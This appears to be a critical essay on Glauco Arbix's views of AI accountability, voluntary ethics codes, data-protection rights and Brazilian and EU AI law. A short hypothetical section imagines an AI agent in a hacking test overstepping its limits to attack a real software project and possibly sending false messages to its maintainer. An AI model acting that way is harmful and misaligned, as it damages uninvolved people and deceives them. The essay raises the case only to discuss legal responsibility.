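San Francisco's ban was still in force in 2024, but the *Washington Post* reported that May that the city's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches for them since the ban. None produced a match. The department said these requests had broken the city's rules, yet it faced no consequences. This supports Arbix's view that rules have to apply to institutions, but it also shows that a ban is not enough if nobody enforces it.

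### What the law gives a refused applicant

Arbix writes that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, established every user's right to ask about the logic behind algorithmic decisions. He adds that article 20 of the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, reflected this right. The two laws differ more than he suggests:

| | GDPR | LGPD, article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Fully automated, affecting the person's interests |
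| Information | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Clear and adequate information about criteria and procedures |
| Challenge | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if the decision rests on a contract or consent | A review, but not necessarily by a person |

His summary overstates these rights. Both sets cover only fully automated decisions, so a bank can argue that they don't apply if a clerk approves the software's decision. General information about the software's logic may not tell an applicant why the bank refused her. The GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation of the particular decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding. A Brazilian company can also withhold information as a trade secret. If it does, article 20 allows the data protection authority to audit the system for discrimination. Arbix doesn't mention this power, although it is the part of the article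 that best supports his argument for auditability.

Brazil's LGPD, as enacted in August 2018, gave people the right to have a "natural person" review automated decisions. That December, President Michel Temer removed those words through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but needs later approval from Congress. Congress restored a version of the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it that July, saying it would harm the business models of many companies, especially start-ups. Congress let the veto stand. A bank can therefore argue that a second automated check counts as a review.

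All of this happened before Arbix submitted his article in March 2020. He calls human supervision practically mandatory in sensitive areas but doesn't mention that his country had just removed it from this right.

European judges have since brought the GDPR closer to his description. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it, so lenders can less easily avoid the rules by having a clerk sign off. In February 2025, in the case of a customer refused a phone contract costing €10 a month, it ruled that such a person is entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. But the European Commission moved in the opposite direction in November 2025, when it proposed letting firms automate a decision needed for a contract even where a person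 could make it.

Serec (2023) recounts in *Transparência na Inteligência Artificial* that Brazil's Congress made data protection a constitutional right in February 2022. Going into 2026, however, article 20 of the data protection law still guaranteed a review without requiring a human to do it. The AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would restore human review for high-risk systems.

Both laws also place these duties mainly on the organisation that decides how to use the personal data, which in a loan case is usually the bank. The firm that built the software may have no duties to the applicant under either law. Arbix holds creators mainly responsible, so even a stronger article 20 would only partly put his thesis into practice.

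### Who answers for an AI agent?

The thesis is harder to apply when a system acts largely on its own. Suppose a public body is testing how well an AI agent built by a private company can break into computer systems. During the test, the agent goes beyond the exercise and attacks a real software project, whose maintainer notices before any damage is done.

Under Arbix's thesis of 2020, the company would be responsible because it created a highly autonomous system. But if the testers had given the agent internet access and switched off its safeguards, the position in his lecture would fit the case better, because under it the testers are also responsible for the conditions of the test. Like the cyclists, either the company or the testers could have prevented the attack, while the maintainer could not.

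An agent with internet access and no safeguards hitting a real target is a foreseeable kind of accident, even if, as Matthias might say, nobody could have predicted this particular attack. Once one such attack is known, ignorance is no excuse for anyone who runs a similar test, or for a company that releases a new version without trying to correct the behaviour.

The case also gives some reason to doubt Arbix's remark about metaphor. If the agent had also sent the maintainer false messages to get its code accepted, many people would call it dishonest, a word nobody uses for an unreliable lift. Perhaps a machine can be untrustworthy in something close to the human sense. But it still couldn't compensate the maintainer if an attack did damage, whereas the company and the public body could.

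## Why does Arbix think voluntary ethics principles fall short, and what would he add?

Arbix thinks the ethics codes, guidelines and boards that organisations adopt voluntarily fall short mainly because nobody has to obey them. He would keep them but back them with more precise laws, committees that can stop a project, and ethical training for the people who make and regulate AI.

He begins with what the codes have in common. In 2020 Arbix saw the start of a consensus around five principles, a list he took from Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Global Landscape of Ethics Guidelines* (2019), they collected 84 sets of AI guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies and recorded which principles each one mentioned:

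| Principle | Documents mentioning it | Share of the 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |

Counting mentions can make the agreement look deeper than it is. Jobin and her colleagues found that the documents differed widely on what the principles meant and how to carry them out. Few defined responsibility, and different documents assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. The sample also included no guidelines from any individual South American country. Arbix mentions none of this, though the disagreement over meaning would have helped his case.

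### Four objections to the codes

Arbix's main objection is the lack of enforcement. In 2020 he wrote that "in most cases" the codes have no enforcement mechanism of their own. In the 2021 chapter in the volume by Cozman and colleagues, he dropped the qualification and wrote that they have none. The earlier wording was more accurate, since a professional association can expel a member who breaks its code, and US regulators can act against a company that deceives customers with a false promise.

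Google's record illustrates the objection better than anything Arbix cites. In March 2019 the company announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, then closed it just over a week later after employees protested against one of its members. Google had also promised in its 2018 AI principles not to design AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, and nobody outside the company could have stopped it.

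Arbix also says that codes don't always identify the real problem. He gives no example, but his loan app could serve as one. A bank could promise not to discriminate and delete every applicant's gender from its data, when the problem was how its programmers had defined a good borrower.

Thirdly, people can apply the same principle in conflicting ways. Suppose a bank promises to treat two groups fairly. Of 100 applicants in group A, 80 would repay a loan, and of 100 in group B, 40 would. If the bank could predict perfectly who would repay and lent to exactly those people, group B would get half as many loans as group A. If it instead approved 60 people from each group, it would have to refuse at least 20 good borrowers in group A and lend to at least 20 people in group B who wouldn't repay. Both policies have some claim to be fair, and the bank can't tell which to choose from the word "fairness"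 in a code. Arbix thinks it naive, or arrogant, to believe that anyone can simplify such a principle and encode it in an algorithm.

Arbix's last objection, for which he cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, is that developers, scientists or company laboratories may settle the ethics of AI among themselves, without much public debate. Lawmaking, by contrast, has checks and balances and at least some democratic participation. (The article he cites, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, is mostly about whether robots should have moral standing.) Brazil's AI bill has since provided an example of such participation. A committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, held 12 public hearings on the bill between May and September 2025, according to a report by the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

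### What is the best case for voluntary principles?

The strongest argument for voluntary principles is that a company can change its own rules in a week. A senator introduced Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in May 2023, and it was still not law in early December 2026. In a country without an AI law, companies' own rules may be most of what governs AI.

Voluntary principles can also prepare the way for law. The original bill, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), lists transparency, explainability, auditability and non-maleficence among its principles, and these are largely the terms the voluntary codes use. The European Union has gone further and combined the two. In July 2025 it published a code of practice that makers of general-purpose AI models can sign to help show that they comply with its AI Act. Google signed the code and Meta refused, but Meta must still obey the Act. Much of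 Arbix's criticism doesn't apply to this kind of code because it is backed by law.

Arbix wrote in 2020 that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, dominate AI and directly influence how governments draft regulation. If so, the companies that wrote the voluntary codes may also be writing the law.

The history of the Brazilian bill gives this some support. Shortly before the Senate voted, the news site Brasil de Fato reported resistance from the national industry confederation and from platforms including Google and Meta. Senators then removed social media recommendation algorithms from the bill's list of high-risk systems as part of a deal with the opposition. The change suited the platforms, although opposition senators had their own objections about freedom of expression.

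But companies can also lose, as they did in December 2026, when the Chamber passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets. Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs* (2026) reports that the bill resembles an EU law and that American technology companies opposed it. Google could drop its promise about weapons on its own, but to weaken a bill it has to persuade a majority of legislators, and its opponents can lobby them too. Company influence is a good reason to watch lawmaking closely, but it doesn't make codes the better option.

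### What would Arbix add?

Arbix's most concrete proposal is for companies and universities to expand their expert committees and give them enough legitimacy to monitor, evaluate and even halt projects. A committee would step in when a project departed from the ethical standards the organisation had publicly announced. This would give an ethics code some force inside a company, but the company could still get its way by changing those standards. Arbix doesn't say who would appoint the members, or whether the company could dismiss them for opposing a project.

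He also wants everyone who works on AI projects, from developers to policymakers, to be trained to deal with the social effects of what they make, and to have their "ethical consistency" assessed. Training is hard to object to, but the assessment is stranger, because an examiner would need to know the right answers and Arbix says there is no ready recipe for settling ethical disagreements.

Arbix proposes human rights as a standard. He thinks asking how machine learning benefits or harms people's rights would make the debate less abstract. His main reference is the 2018 Toronto Declaration on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, which Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now launched with other organisations. The Declaration isn't binding, but it relies on human rights treaties that are. It calls on governments to prevent discrimination in the systems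 they use and to hold private companies to account. Under the Declaration, companies should look for discriminatory effects, act on them and publish what they have done, and anyone they harm should have an effective remedy.

Arbix says the Declaration's guidelines could support public policy in four directions:

1. Create formal and informal forums, national and state, where government, business, universities and civil society design the governance of AI.
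2. Record, document and debate examples of good ethical practice.
3. Advance the discussion of procedures for reducing ethical risks in building AI systems.
4. Encourage ethical training for new generations of AI researchers at every level of education.

None of the four proposals would require a company to do anything. They are much milder than the Declaration, which is surprising given Arbix's complaint that codes lack enforcement. They look more like the programme of a research funding agency, the kind of body he used to run. He does call a regulatory framework essential, but he names no regulator, penalty or deadline, so it is unclear how strict the framework would be.

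In the closing pages of the 2021 chapter, Arbix kept the committees, the training and a general call for civil society and governments to work together, but left out human rights, the Declaration and the four directions.

### Can ethics vary by society if rights are universal?

Arbix's appeal to human rights, which are supposed to belong to everybody everywhere, fits awkwardly with his view of ethics. He writes that ethical principles vary over time and from place to place, and that this diversity is good, not an obstacle to remove. He thinks terms such as fairness mean more when they reflect the values of each society. In 2024 he repeated that human values are varied and changing.

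If most people in a country approved of lenders charging an ethnic minority higher interest, a loan algorithm that did so would match local values but violate the right to equal treatment. Arbix doesn't say which should prevail.

He could treat rights as a minimum and let societies differ above it. Every country would have to ban the ethnic surcharge, but one might let lenders consider an applicant's age while another didn't. Countries could also choose differently between the two lending policies for groups A and B. This would keep most of what he values in diversity, although he would have to accept that some local values are wrong.

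He could also rely on rights as law without defending their philosophical basis. Brazil ratified the UN convention against racial discrimination in 1968, so a Brazilian can hold the state to it without first proving that it expresses a universal truth. This approach would suit a writer who wants enforceable rules, but it works less well in countries that haven't signed the treaties or that ignore them.

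Rights are also less concrete than he hopes. The bank faces much the same choice under "non-discrimination" as it did under "fairness". But a refused applicant can take a dispute about rights to court, and later judges can build on the ruling. So rights, like law in general, are better than codes mainly because they can be enforced.

### From "simulacrum" to a partnership with Google

Arbix's language became harsher after the release of ChatGPT. In his 2024 essay he called the self-regulation of large language models a "simulacrum", an imitation with no real effect. He said it merely prolonged the policy that had guided digital technology since the 1970s, and he blamed that policy for today's mass disinformation. He wrote that governments everywhere have an obligation to set limits on AI research and development as well as on its use. He wanted them to act early rather than only react to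 what had already happened.

His evidence for this comes mostly from the wider history of digital technology, not from studies of whether AI companies kept their promises. He also cites a Stanford report that AI incidents and controversies increased 26-fold between 2012 and 2021. That is weak evidence about self-regulation, because far more people were using AI by 2021 and probably more of them were reporting its failures. His stronger point is that 2023 produced many international statements about AI but few laws. Brazil, 27 other countries and the EU signed one of these statements, the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.

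In the same essay, Arbix repeated that he wants limits that don't suffocate creativity and innovation. That goal is easy to agree with in general, but a limit on research will sometimes stop a project that somebody considers innovative, and he never says what he would be willing to give up.

About eighteen months later he helped to launch a chair with Google, one of the companies that dominate the field. The *Cátedra IA Responsável* ("Responsible AI Chair", 2025) belongs to USP's Institute of Advanced Studies. Arbix spoke at the launch as one of its founders, though he gave himself no title. He said "we" went to Google because Brazil needs to learn, absorb and develop AI quickly, and "we" invited Pacheco to lead the chair. He acknowledged that a company is a different kind of institution from a university and that disagreements might arise, which he hoped to overcome through dialogue and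 mutual respect.

The title of the *Valor Econômico* article, that a responsible AI will not emerge automatically, could have come from Arbix's 2020 text. But Pacheco and colleagues rely mainly on research, training and cooperation to produce such AI. They mention the AI bill neutrally, as an attempt to regulate through risk governance, and don't ask Congress to pass it. They add that Brazil can do more, for example through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. The original bill already provided for these. The article doesn't discuss simulacra or companies that constrain governments.

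There are innocent explanations for the change in tone. People don't usually attack a partner in a launch article, especially when one of the partner's directors is a co-author. Arbix has always wanted to include business in the discussion, and the AI centre where he works already had IBM as a partner. Google also has technical skills that he admits he and his colleagues lack, and it knows things about its systems that no outside researcher could discover alone.

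There is still a conflict of interest. The chair intends to work on regulation, and Brazil would regulate Google under a bill the company had resisted a year earlier. *Valor*, which published the article and might have been expected to examine the arrangement, is a member of the chair's council. This doesn't show that Google has changed Arbix's mind. But he told readers in 2020 to look at the institutions around a technology, and by that standard they should know who pays for the chair and whether Google can influence what the chair publishes. The chair would best show its independence by defending a rule that Google opposes.

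### Which of his demands has the law met by late 2026?

Brazilian law has met few of them so far, because the AI bill, which the Senate approved on 10 December 2024, is stuck in the Chamber. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because the text wasn't finished and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first, as Lins reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber had still not voted in early December.

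A narrower bill on the rights of consumers who use AI has also advanced, but it is still at an early stage. A Chamber committee approved it in June, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill would require transparency, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination.

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans, including one on certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. The Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules closest to Arbix's concerns cover high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They were originally due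 to apply on 2 August 2026 too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

On paper, the two texts meet several of his demands:

| What Arbix wants | Brazil's bill, as the Senate passed it | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations for the people affected | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, for many high-risk systems |
| Duties for the makers of AI | Yes | Yes |
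| Human rights as the yardstick | Risk levels depend partly on fundamental rights | Some users must assess the effects on fundamental rights |
| Outside power to stop a system | Yes, for regulators | Yes, for public authorities |
| Internal committees that can halt projects | Not required | Not required |

The Brazilian bill sets risk levels by how a system affects human life and fundamental rights, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported on the day of the Senate vote, which is close to the criterion Arbix proposed in 2020. Both the bill and Arbix's proposal go further than data protection laws, including article 20 of the LGPD, by giving duties to the company that builds a system as well as to the bank that uses it.

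Neither text would require a company to have an ethics committee, let alone give it the power to stop a project. A regulator often learns about a system only when it is ready for sale or after somebody has complained, whereas an internal committee could step in while the programmers were still deciding what counts as creditworthy.
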